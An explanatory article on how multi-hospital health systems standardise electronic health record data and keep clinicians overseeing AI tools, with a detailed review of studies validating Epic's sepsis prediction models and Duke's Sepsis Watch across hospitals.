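# Data standardisation and clinician oversight of AI in multi-hospital health systems

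## Hospital records, standards and the clinician in the loop

A multi-hospital health system is one organisation that runs several hospitals, usually along with clinics and laboratories. Each hospital keeps its patients' diagnoses, test results, orders and notes in an electronic health record (EHR), which is both a database and the software that staff work in. Data standardisation means putting the records of different hospitals into one form so that the same program can use all of them. Clinician oversight is how doctors and nurses check, accept or reject what an artificial intelligence (AI) tool produces. The tool takes its inputs from the EHR, so if a hospital's records differ from those the developers used, it can make errors that are hard to see from the bedside. The clinician may be the last person able to notice them.

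In the United States, the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with a certified electronic health record (EHR) rose from roughly 10% in 2008 to 96% by 2021, according to Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues (2026) in *A problem of Epic proportion*. Congress set aside $27 billion during that period to encourage the use of EHRs, but the money did more to increase adoption than data sharing. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* (2026), a review of the standards for exchanging health data, notes that isolated electronic systems can reproduce many of the problems of paper records.

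### Why one system keeps many kinds of record

Mergers explain a good deal of the variety. A hospital that joins a system arrives with its own EHR, and its new owner may leave it in place for years. Healthcare IT News' *Mergers and acquisitions not leading to promised EHR integration* describes a study by A. Jay Holmgren and Julia Adler-Milstein, who used national survey data from 2012 to 2016. Of 88 hospitals that changed hands between 2012 and 2014, 21% already used the new owner's main vendor, 35% switched to it and 44% did not, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Only one-third of hospitals switch to new owner's EHR after acquisition*. Most of those that switched took one or two years. These figures are old, and the market has since become more concentrated. By 2024, Epic alone supplied the EHR for 42.3% of American acute care hospitals, which held 54.9% of the beds. A hospital acquired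 today is probably more likely to use the buyer's system already.

Clinics and specialties add to the variety of record systems. The average American health system deals with 18 EHR vendors when outpatient clinics and affiliated practices are included, according to *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research* (2023). Some of this variety is deliberate. UPMC's *Should health systems consolidate records systems to a single EHR?* reports that the Pittsburgh system had come down to five EHRs at the time, and that one of its executives did not expect it to reach one, partly because of the cost and partly because some products suit particular specialties, such as oncology, better than others. *Deployment of a Free-Text Analytics Platform* (2022), an account from University College London Hospitals, also attributes the mix of systems within one organisation to the differing needs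 of its specialties.

Hospitals that buy from the same vendor can still end up with differently configured record systems. *Evolving competencies to align electronic medical records* (2022) followed three Dutch hospitals as they installed new systems. Two chose the same American vendor, whose product comes partly standardised but leaves many configuration choices to local teams, who make them differently.

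*What Every Reader Should Know About Studies Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Kohane, Aronow and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of troponin T, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. This test can have dozens of local codes at a single hospital, because separate laboratories each use their own and because the technology changes over the years. A large organisation such as the Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health system for military veterans, can have hundreds of thousands of local codes for laboratory measurements alone.

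### Four kinds of difference

It helps to sort the differences into structure, code, unit and recording practice, because the remedies are not the same.

Structure means the table or field in which a fact sits. Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared children's admissions at The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto with those at Stanford's children's hospital in California. To find a diagnosis, they had to search a table called "condition_occurrence" in the Stanford data and one called "diagnosis" in the Toronto data. A program written for either database would fail on the other, but this is a kind of failure that people notice.

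Two hospitals can record the same fact in the same place but use different codes for it, as with the many codes for troponin T. Kohane and colleagues warn that the meaning of a single code can also vary from one hospital to another, because they use different troponin tests and normal ranges.

Hospitals can also record the same test in different units. Creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to judge how well the kidneys work, appears mostly in milligrams per decilitre in American records and in micromoles per litre in Canadian ones. One milligram per decilitre equals about 88 micromoles per litre. If an ordinary Canadian result of 88 were read as milligrams per decilitre, it would be far higher than a doctor would expect in a living patient. A range check would easily catch an error that large, but it could miss one caused by a smaller conversion factor.

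Recording practice is what staff measure, when they measure it and how they write it down. Guo and colleagues looked for hyperkalaemia (too much potassium in the blood) in both laboratory results and diagnosis codes. Potassium was above the hospital's own normal range in 9.2% of Toronto admissions and 6.5% of Stanford admissions, but staff had entered a diagnosis code for hyperkalaemia in only 0.1% of Toronto admissions (38 of 59,298), against 1.4% at Stanford. The laboratory figures should be compared with care, because the two hospitals set different normal ranges for potassium and Toronto ran fewer tests per day. With one fixed cut-off for severe cases at both sites, Stanford had more of them, 2.4% against 1.4%. That difference is less than twofold, so it cannot explain the roughly twentyfold difference in diagnosis codes. A model that relied on those codes would find almost no hyperkalaemia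 in Toronto, even if an engineer had matched the two hospitals' tables correctly.

The frequency of measurement also varies, which matters because developers sometimes use the number of entries as a sign of how closely staff are watching a patient. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density*, counted heart-rate entries during the first 24 hours of intensive care in a large database of American hospitals. Nurses' charts averaged about 35 entries per stay and the automatic monitor feed about 274, and the two counts were almost unrelated for the same stays. Across 60 hospitals, differences between hospitals accounted for about 35% of the variation in the nurses' counts, and differences between units within a hospital for about 4%. Mikkelsen had excluded eight other hospitals whose charts were so sparse that they had probably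 sent only part of their data to the database. With those hospitals included, the hospital share was 44%. Some of the remaining 35% may also reflect incomplete data rather than charting habits.

Free text has the same problem. In *Development and validation of natural language processing algorithms*, Wang, Hilsman and colleagues (2025) tested how well one program picked out sleep problems from the notes of people with Alzheimer's disease at three American universities. At Pittsburgh it found most of the true mentions but also flagged many false ones. At Florida and Houston it missed many true mentions, though the ones it flagged were usually correct.

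Much information is also never recorded. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* (2026) drew on five intensive care databases in which 40% to 100% of laboratory values were missing, depending on the site and the test. Missing entries can also be ambiguous, and Kohane and colleagues note that a patient without a code for smoking may well smoke, because staff seldom use those codes.

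Format standards specify a record's structure, codes and units, and a programmer can check the record against them. They have hardly any effect on recording practice. A standard can specify where a diagnosis of hyperkalaemia belongs and which code denotes it, but someone in Toronto still has to enter the diagnosis.

### Code systems, OMOP and FHIR

Four published code systems are common in hospital records. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD) sorts diagnoses into categories, and hospitals use it for statistics and often for billing. SNOMED CT is larger and more detailed, and also covers symptoms, findings, procedures and parts of the body. LOINC identifies tests and measurements. For example, it has a code for "potassium in blood serum", but the result itself is stored elsewhere in the record. RxNorm identifies drugs on the American market by ingredient,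 strength and form.

The systems overlap, so a project that wants consistent data has to choose among them. *New implementation of data standards for AI in oncology* (García-Lezana, Bobowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how EuCanImage, a European project to build AI for cancer imaging, did this. The project used SNOMED CT for general clinical concepts, a cancer branch of ICD for tumour types, LOINC for some tests and RxNorm for medicines, and turned to another cancer vocabulary when none of these had the right term. The clinicians first had to agree on what data to collect. They met every two weeks for about eighteen months and settled on 8 to 39 variables for each of seven clinical questions.

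Two standards supply the structure for coded records in most current work. One of them, OMOP, is named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, a public-private body that grew out of a 2007 US drug-safety law. Looking for rare side effects meant searching many hospitals' databases at once, so the partnership designed a common data model with a fixed set of tables for people, visits, conditions, drugs, measurements and so on, and a list of standard codes to fill them. A hospital copies its records into these tables, and analysts run their queries on the copy.

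FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), introduced by the standards organisation HL7 in 2011, is a standard for moving data between programs. It divides a health record into small packages called resources, such as Patient, Condition or Observation, which one program can request from another. An application would use FHIR to request the latest potassium result for the patient in bed 12, whereas a researcher who wants every potassium result from the past ten years would use an OMOP database.

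Adopting FHIR does not by itself make data uniform. Purmal, Matheny and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Challenges Querying OMOP-transformed EHR Data from Different Healthcare Organizations*, point out that FHIR does not require anyone to harmonise the source data first, so a valid exchange can deliver a local code unknown to the receiving hospital. *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe* (2026) argues more broadly that treating interoperability as a matter of data format is too narrow, because a diagnosis code or laboratory value also has to mean the same thing at every site. FHIR is sometimes used for storage as well as exchange. EuCanImage chose it for permanent storage because it suited long-term sharing through a repository, but then had to devise its own ways of representing missing information and disguised dates. Lian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Static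 Records to Virtual Digital Patients*, call FHIR and OMOP complementary and say that moving data between them takes explicit rules and validation.

### Three routes to standardisation

The most thorough way to standardise records is to put every hospital on one shared EHR. Two academic hospitals in Amsterdam both used the same system from 2016 and merged in 2018, according to *Quality of care after a horizontal merger between two large academic hospitals*. Buyers in the United States often promise the same. When WVU Health System in West Virginia announced plans to acquire Independence Health System in Pennsylvania, its chief executive said the deal would bring Epic to every hospital, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mergers drive hospitals to switch EHRs*.

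Putting hospitals on the same vendor's record system has real benefits. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite research that scored interoperability at 0.68 between sites with the same vendor and 0.22 between sites with different vendors. They also put the cost of migrating a large health system at between hundreds of millions of dollars and more than a billion. They favour antitrust enforcement against Epic, which gives them a reason to emphasise costs, but they also present the company's defence at some length. Hospitals on a shared system can still differ in how they configure and use it.

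Conversion to a common data model is a cheaper and less disruptive route. The hospitals keep their EHRs and copy the contents into shared tables such as OMOP's. Purmal and colleagues tested this approach by running a single query on OMOP data from two neighbours, the San Francisco veterans' hospital system and the University of California, San Francisco. The query brought together 187 creatinine results, some from each place, but for only five patients. Each database had its own identifiers, so the researchers needed social security numbers to match patients. Two databases that both follow OMOP can also still differ in structure and code. The researchers' first attempt to count visits to specialists found none at the university, because the two organisations coded medical specialties from different lists. Some facts were also in the "measurement" table on one side and the "observation" table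 on the other.

The remaining route is to use exchange standards, chiefly FHIR. Each hospital keeps its own system and sends pieces of the record on request. This works better for current care, such as transferring a patient between hospitals, than for building or testing a model on years of data. The recipient also has to do much of the interpretation. Health systems can combine the routes. A network might share an EHR among its large hospitals, exchange data with its affiliates through FHIR and keep an OMOP copy for research.

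### What the AI tools do and how to measure them

Clinical AI informs the care of individual patients. It includes alerts that someone is at risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or sudden deterioration, suggested diagnoses and advice on treatment. Operational AI helps run the hospital by forecasting how many beds will be free, how many nurses a shift will need or how long a patient will stay. The two can overlap. A forecast of length of stay is meant for operational use, but it affects a patient's care if a doctor under pressure for beds treats it as a discharge date.

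Most clinical alerts are based on a score, and the hospital chooses the alert threshold, the score at which the system notifies someone. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags at that threshold. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold flags more patients with the condition but also more without it, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The same measures apply to any method of classifying patients, including human coding. When Guo and colleagues checked diagnosis codes against laboratory results for seven conditions, the codes had an average sensitivity of 0.20 and a specificity of 0.98. About four in five patients whose results showed a condition had no code for it, though patients whose results did not show the condition were seldom coded as having it.

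The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Developers like to quote the AUROC because it measures ranking across all possible thresholds and so does not depend on which one is chosen. For the same reason, it does not show how many alerts a nurse will receive or how many will be worth responding to.

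For that one needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who really have the condition or go on to develop it. It depends on the sensitivity *s*, the specificity *c* and the prevalence *p*, which is the share of all patients who have the condition:

PPV = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The term *sp* is the proportion of all patients who have the condition and are flagged. The term (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) is the proportion who do not have it but are flagged.

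Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a referral hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, 1,000 admissions include 100 cases. The model flags 80 of them, plus 90 of the 900 patients without it, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 80 out of 170, or 47%. The health system then installs the model in a smaller hospital where only 2% of patients have the condition, so 1,000 admissions include 20 cases. The model flags 16 of them, plus 98 of the 980 patients without it. The PPV drops to 16 out of 114, or 14%, which means about six in seven alerts are false. The model hasn't changed, and its AUROC could be identical at both hospitals.

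If a hospital uses diagnosis codes to define who has the condition, its coding habits affect both the value of *p* and whether each alert is counted as correct. A model could look worse in Toronto than at Stanford simply because Toronto's staff rarely entered the code that would have confirmed its alerts. This is one reason for local validation, testing a model on a hospital's own patients before relying on it there, and for checking some of the charts by hand during that testing.

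### In, on and over the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's actions. Three phrases describe the person's role, but writers do not always use them consistently.

A human is in the loop when a person must review or approve an AI output before it affects care, as when a doctor has to sign an antibiotic order drafted by a program. A human is on the loop when the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in, as when software assigns beds and a manager watches the assignments. Over the loop, the loosest of the three, usually refers to people who set the terms on which a system operates and review its results in bulk, not one by one. A committee that approves a model for certain wards, chooses its alert threshold and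 can switch it off has this role. The framework that Lian and colleagues propose has people in two of these positions. Clinicians may reject or override any output, and a governance body approves uses and updates. The framework has not yet been built into a working system.

An alert that a doctor can ignore counts as keeping the clinician in the loop, since nothing happens to the patient until the doctor acts. But this oversight covers only the patients the model flags. The hypothetical model raises no alert for the 20% of cases it misses, so the clinician has to spot them unaided.

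A clinician assigned to review an AI's output does not necessarily check it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after many have proved useless, and it is a particular risk at the smaller hospital, where six in seven alarms are false. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. Users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Their position paper is mostly about settings other than hospitals, but a doctor signing off the fortieth suggestion of the day is in much the same situation.

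Labels such as "in the loop" therefore leave out most of what matters in practice. Five questions give a fuller description of any oversight protocol:

1. Who sees the output? It might go to the bedside nurse, the treating doctor or a separate team watching from another building, and they differ in training, workload and authority to act.
2. When do they see it? Advice that arrives after the doctor has already decided serves as a check on the decision. If it arrives before, it can shape the decision.
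3. What must they do? Some protocols ask for a click to acknowledge. Others require an examination of the patient, or a written reason for an override, meaning a decision to reject or depart from the recommendation.
4. What happens if nobody responds? The alert may lapse, repeat, or pass to someone more senior after a set time. In a system that acts by default, silence amounts to consent.
5. What is recorded? A log that holds only the alerts is of limited use. To tell a clinician who looked and disagreed from one who never opened the message, the hospital also needs the response, its time and the reason.

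## One sepsis model in many hospitals

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but clinicians have to recognise the condition first. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor, explains that the symptoms are vague, so it can be hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

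Epic built a sepsis model into its EHR to detect sepsis sooner. The model uses data already in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, usually every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and the second in 2022. By August 2025 the second was running in 731 hospitals, according to company figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 organisations were still using the first, so findings about it still matter to some hospitals.

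### The first version

Version 1 of the sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, roughly a weighted sum of the inputs with a limit on the size of the weights. Epic developed it on pooled data from three health organisations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, so its sensitivity was 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), but sepsis occurred in only 843 of those, which gives a PPV of 12%. Doctors would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had been slow to give antibiotics, so its alerts could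 have helped in 7% of sepsis cases.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between these results and Epic's to how the company defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic relied on billing codes, which staff use differently from one hospital to another, and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. Singh considered this definition of little clinical use but did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

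A 2023 study compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in a single network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. A later review by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, gives the figures for each hospital. In the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56. In the two with the least sepsis, at 4.0% and 4.8%, it was 0.72. Hospitals in between followed this pattern less closely. One with an incidence of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60, and another with 8.2% had 0.70.

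The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. On a cancer ward, for example, a patient without sepsis may also have a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts.

### Antibiotic orders as a predictor

Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at noon, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. At 12:15 the model recalculates, and the new order pushes the patient's score over the alert threshold. At 1:00 a blood result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. If an evaluation measures warning time back from when the formal criteria were met, the model will appear to have given 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis 15 minutes before the alert.

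*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) calls this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. Epic's definition of sepsis onset probably made the leakage worse. If sepsis is defined as beginning when a clinician intervenes, orders for antibiotics and tests will look like excellent predictors in the training data.

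The researchers tested for leakage using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. They then used only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, and the PPV was 5%. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

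Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because an earlier cut-off also gives the model less data. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Under the same restriction, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The shortage of early data may therefore account for more than half of the drop in Epic's model.

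A model that relies on clinicians' orders also relies on local ordering habits. If doctors at one hospital order blood cultures at the first sign of fever and doctors at another wait, the same score could mean different things at each, even if both hospitals use identical codes and units.

### The second version in four health systems

Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each one corrects errors left by those before it. Epic also lets customers retrain the model on their own patients' data. Epic trained Version 2 on the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a decline in organ function at around the same time. Researchers infer the suspicion from a culture order and antibiotics in the EHR. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that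 medicines are still among the model's inputs.

Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Each system had already tuned the model to its own historical data. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large academic hospital that takes complex cases. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed one safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. Because each health system chooses its own alert threshold, the researchers compared the sites at whatever score gave a sensitivity of 60%.

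| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis incidence before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis incidence after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
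| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 2 is a clear improvement on version 1, which ran silently at the same sites and had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 0.07 and 0.14. Leakage also seems to be a much smaller problem in version 2. When Wong and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, the median warning ahead of the clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

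There are two reasons for some caution about leakage. First, the alerts were live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the incidence of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced. Second, Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Under Sepsis-3, AUROC did not drop when they removed scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first lactate order.

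### Positive predictive value and the alert threshold

The PPV formula from the background section shows where the false alerts come from. Michigan had a sensitivity of 0.60, a specificity of 0.83 and, after exclusions, a sepsis incidence of 4.1%:

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 13%

MetroHealth had the same sensitivity, a specificity of 0.96 and an incidence of 1.8%:

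PPV = (0.60 × 0.018) / (0.60 × 0.018 + 0.04 × 0.982) = 0.0108 / 0.0501 = 22%

The first result matches the published figure. The second is slightly above the published 20% because the inputs are rounded, and a specificity of 95.6% would give 20%.

MetroHealth had less than half of Michigan's sepsis incidence but a higher PPV, unlike the background section's example, where the hospital with less sepsis had the lower PPV. MetroHealth's PPV was higher because the model's specificity was higher there. The model raised false alerts for 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth, compared with 17% at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 6%. Oregon had a lower AUROC than Emory or MetroHealth, but it had the highest PPV of the four because sepsis was much more common there. A health system that compared its hospitals by AUROC alone would get the order of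 their false-alert rates wrong.

The thresholds differ even more. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory could use 37. If one organisation owned both and set a single threshold of 14, the Emory hospitals would catch more than 60% of their cases but get many more alerts than they needed to reach that target. At 37, Michigan would get fewer alerts but miss more patients. At 25, Emory would still get more alerts than it needed, and Michigan would still catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

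Each of the four sites had tuned the model separately, which complicates the comparison because a score of 30 did not come from the same calculation at each. A health system could avoid this by tuning one model on data from all its hospitals, as Mass General Brigham did for two academic centres, five community hospitals and two critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural hospitals). That model's AUROC was similar in all three groups: 0.88 in the academic centres, 0.90 in the community hospitals and 0.89 in the critical access hospitals. But sepsis incidence ranged from 3.9% in the academic centres to 0.9% in the critical access hospitals.

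At a threshold of 9, the Mass General Brigham model flagged 82% of sepsis cases and 19% of patients without sepsis, for an overall PPV of 11%. If those two rates held at every hospital, the PPV would be about 15% in the academic centres and 4% in the critical access hospitals. The real gap may be smaller, since healthier patients tend to have lower scores, as MetroHealth's results suggest. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity also varied with the type of patient. It was 9 for the whole population but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

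### Results per stay and per prediction

Most of these figures treat a hospital stay as one test, although a patient who stays a week gets several hundred scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues analysed the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals per stay and per prediction in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). They used version 2, without local tuning, at an alert threshold of 25. Per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Per prediction, with each score judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

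Part of the reason is how a per-stay analysis chooses which score to count. For patients with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so a false alarm two days earlier would not count. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those stays were short (median 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients who developed sepsis), so the model had few chances to raise a false alarm. This method also requires knowing when sepsis began, which nobody on the ward knows at the time.

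The AUROC of 0.62 is unusually low, though. Wong and colleagues also analysed individual predictions and found an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within twelve hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 within eight, but both used locally tuned models. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and averaged the results. This method compares patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time, which is probably a harder test than comparing new arrivals with patients in their second week.

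The alert burden was heavy in all of these studies. With a twelve-hour window, staff in Wong and colleagues' four systems would have had to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis. The number fell to between 4 and 8 when counted over the whole stay. The per-stay figure is reasonable for deciding whom to put on a watchlist, but the twelve-hour, per-prediction figure is more accurate for estimating how often false alerts will interrupt a nurse's work.

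### What the data can and cannot explain

Case mix and the timing of sepsis account for at least some of the variation between hospitals. Version 2 had its lowest AUROC at the two sites that each consisted of a single academic hospital. These sites had more sepsis, and more of it began after the patient had left the emergency department. The results from Mass General Brigham support this explanation because they compare the same model across settings within one health system. For predictions over eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. However, nobody can say how much each factor contributed, because there were only four health systems and the academic hospitals differed in several ways at once, including having longer stays.

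The timing of blood tests also affects the model's measured sensitivity. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no complete blood count (a routine test of the blood cells), because they are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. If these patients count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and about 54% at Emory. No model could have given much warning of sepsis that was evident within an hour of arrival. But the number of patients with a usable score also depends on how quickly a hospital draws blood and gets a result, which is a matter of staffing and laboratory access.

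A sepsis model's measured performance can depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and scores and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, a range almost as wide as the one across the four health systems. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3 throughout, so a difference in definition does not explain their results. But their definition depends on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients with untreated sepsis and may make sepsis appear more common in hospitals that test more freely.

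These studies do not reveal other possible causes. The researchers did not compare how often nurses chart vital signs at each site, although Mikkelsen's figures for heart-rate entries suggest that the differences could be large. They also did not check whether each site had connected the model's inputs to the right fields. This check is necessary even within one EHR. All nine Mass General Brigham hospitals share the same system, and Dutta and colleagues still had to match the model's inputs to local equivalents. A matching error might show up only as a slightly lower AUROC, which would be indistinguishable from the effect of sicker patients. Since all four of Wong and colleagues' sites had tuned the model, there is also no way to tell how much tuning had already narrowed the gaps.

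Every site in these studies used Epic's EHR, so the variation persisted despite a shared vendor and a common format. The shared EHR made it possible to install the same model in hundreds of hospitals, which would have been far harder if each hospital used a different one.

### Sepsis Watch and the Northwell review

Some models seem to perform better at new hospitals. Duke University trained Sepsis Watch, a recurrent neural network (a type of model suited to data that arrive in sequence), on its own patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 205,005 encounters at Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four emergency departments, two attached to hospitals and two freestanding.

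These results are impressive for a model built in another state several years earlier, but they do not show that Sepsis Watch would beat Epic's model in the same hospital. The test covered only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours. Epic's model also does best in emergency departments, where its per-prediction AUROC was 0.90 at Mass General Brigham. Valan and colleagues used Duke's own definition of sepsis and worked from past records. Several of them belong to the Duke institute that developed Sepsis Watch.

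The model's AUROC was similar across sites, but its PPV varied. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports that at a sensitivity of 60%, PPV was 23.9% and 23.1% at the two hospital departments and 20.1% and 16.3% at the standalone ones. The site with the lowest PPV had the highest AUROC, 0.960. When the researchers instead set each site's threshold to give a PPV of 20%, sensitivity was 76% at the busiest department and 27% at the site with the highest AUROC.

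Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health reviewed 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Version 1 of the sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65. The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. Other tools performed well below Epic's figures, including the index for end-of-life care (0.76 against 0.89) and a tool that predicts missed appointments (0.62 against 0.77).

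Results differed so much between sites that the pooled averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital. Nine of the eleven sepsis results also come from the one network in the 2023 study. Patel and colleagues show that the same threshold can perform very differently in different populations. At a score of 45, the end-of-life index had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% in people with advanced cancer, but 23% and 98% in a general population aged 65 and over. Their second example is less convincing. Two studies of the sepsis model found PPVs of 12% and 8% at the same threshold, but both took place at Michigan, so the difference must have come from something other than the hospital, such as the dates or the definition of sepsis.

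An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies concerned first-generation models and that customers can tune the current sepsis model to local data. Wong and colleagues' results support this reply, but they also show that large differences remain after tuning.

### Local validation and alert silencing

Patel and colleagues recommend that a hospital at least run a model silently before using it, with its scores hidden from clinicians. Mass General Brigham did this for more than five months. The team trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, tested it on different patients in 2024 and checked a random sample of 35 records by hand to confirm that its queries and sepsis definitions worked. It then broke the results down by type of hospital and unit. This breakdown is essential in a multi-hospital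 system because an overall average can hide one hospital with too many alerts and another with too few. Wong and colleagues combine Emory's six hospitals into a single column of results, so readers cannot see any differences among them.

A sepsis model is hardest to validate at small hospitals. The two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham had 102 sepsis cases during the study, or about 50 each. With 50 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% could reflect a true value from about 46% to 74%. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for tuning version 2, and at the rate in this study, one of these hospitals would need nearly three years to reach that number. In practice, such a hospital has to share a model with larger hospitals, whose patients will dominate the training data. It can still have its own alert threshold, but will need to revise it as cases build up.

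Local validation measures how well a model ranks and flags patients, not whether its alerts help them. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes with Epic's model, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44%. They considered the study open to serious bias, partly because it used billing codes to identify patients.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeat alerts about the same patient for a set time after the first, though this does not make the first alert more accurate. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the total number of alerts, but the PPV remained low.

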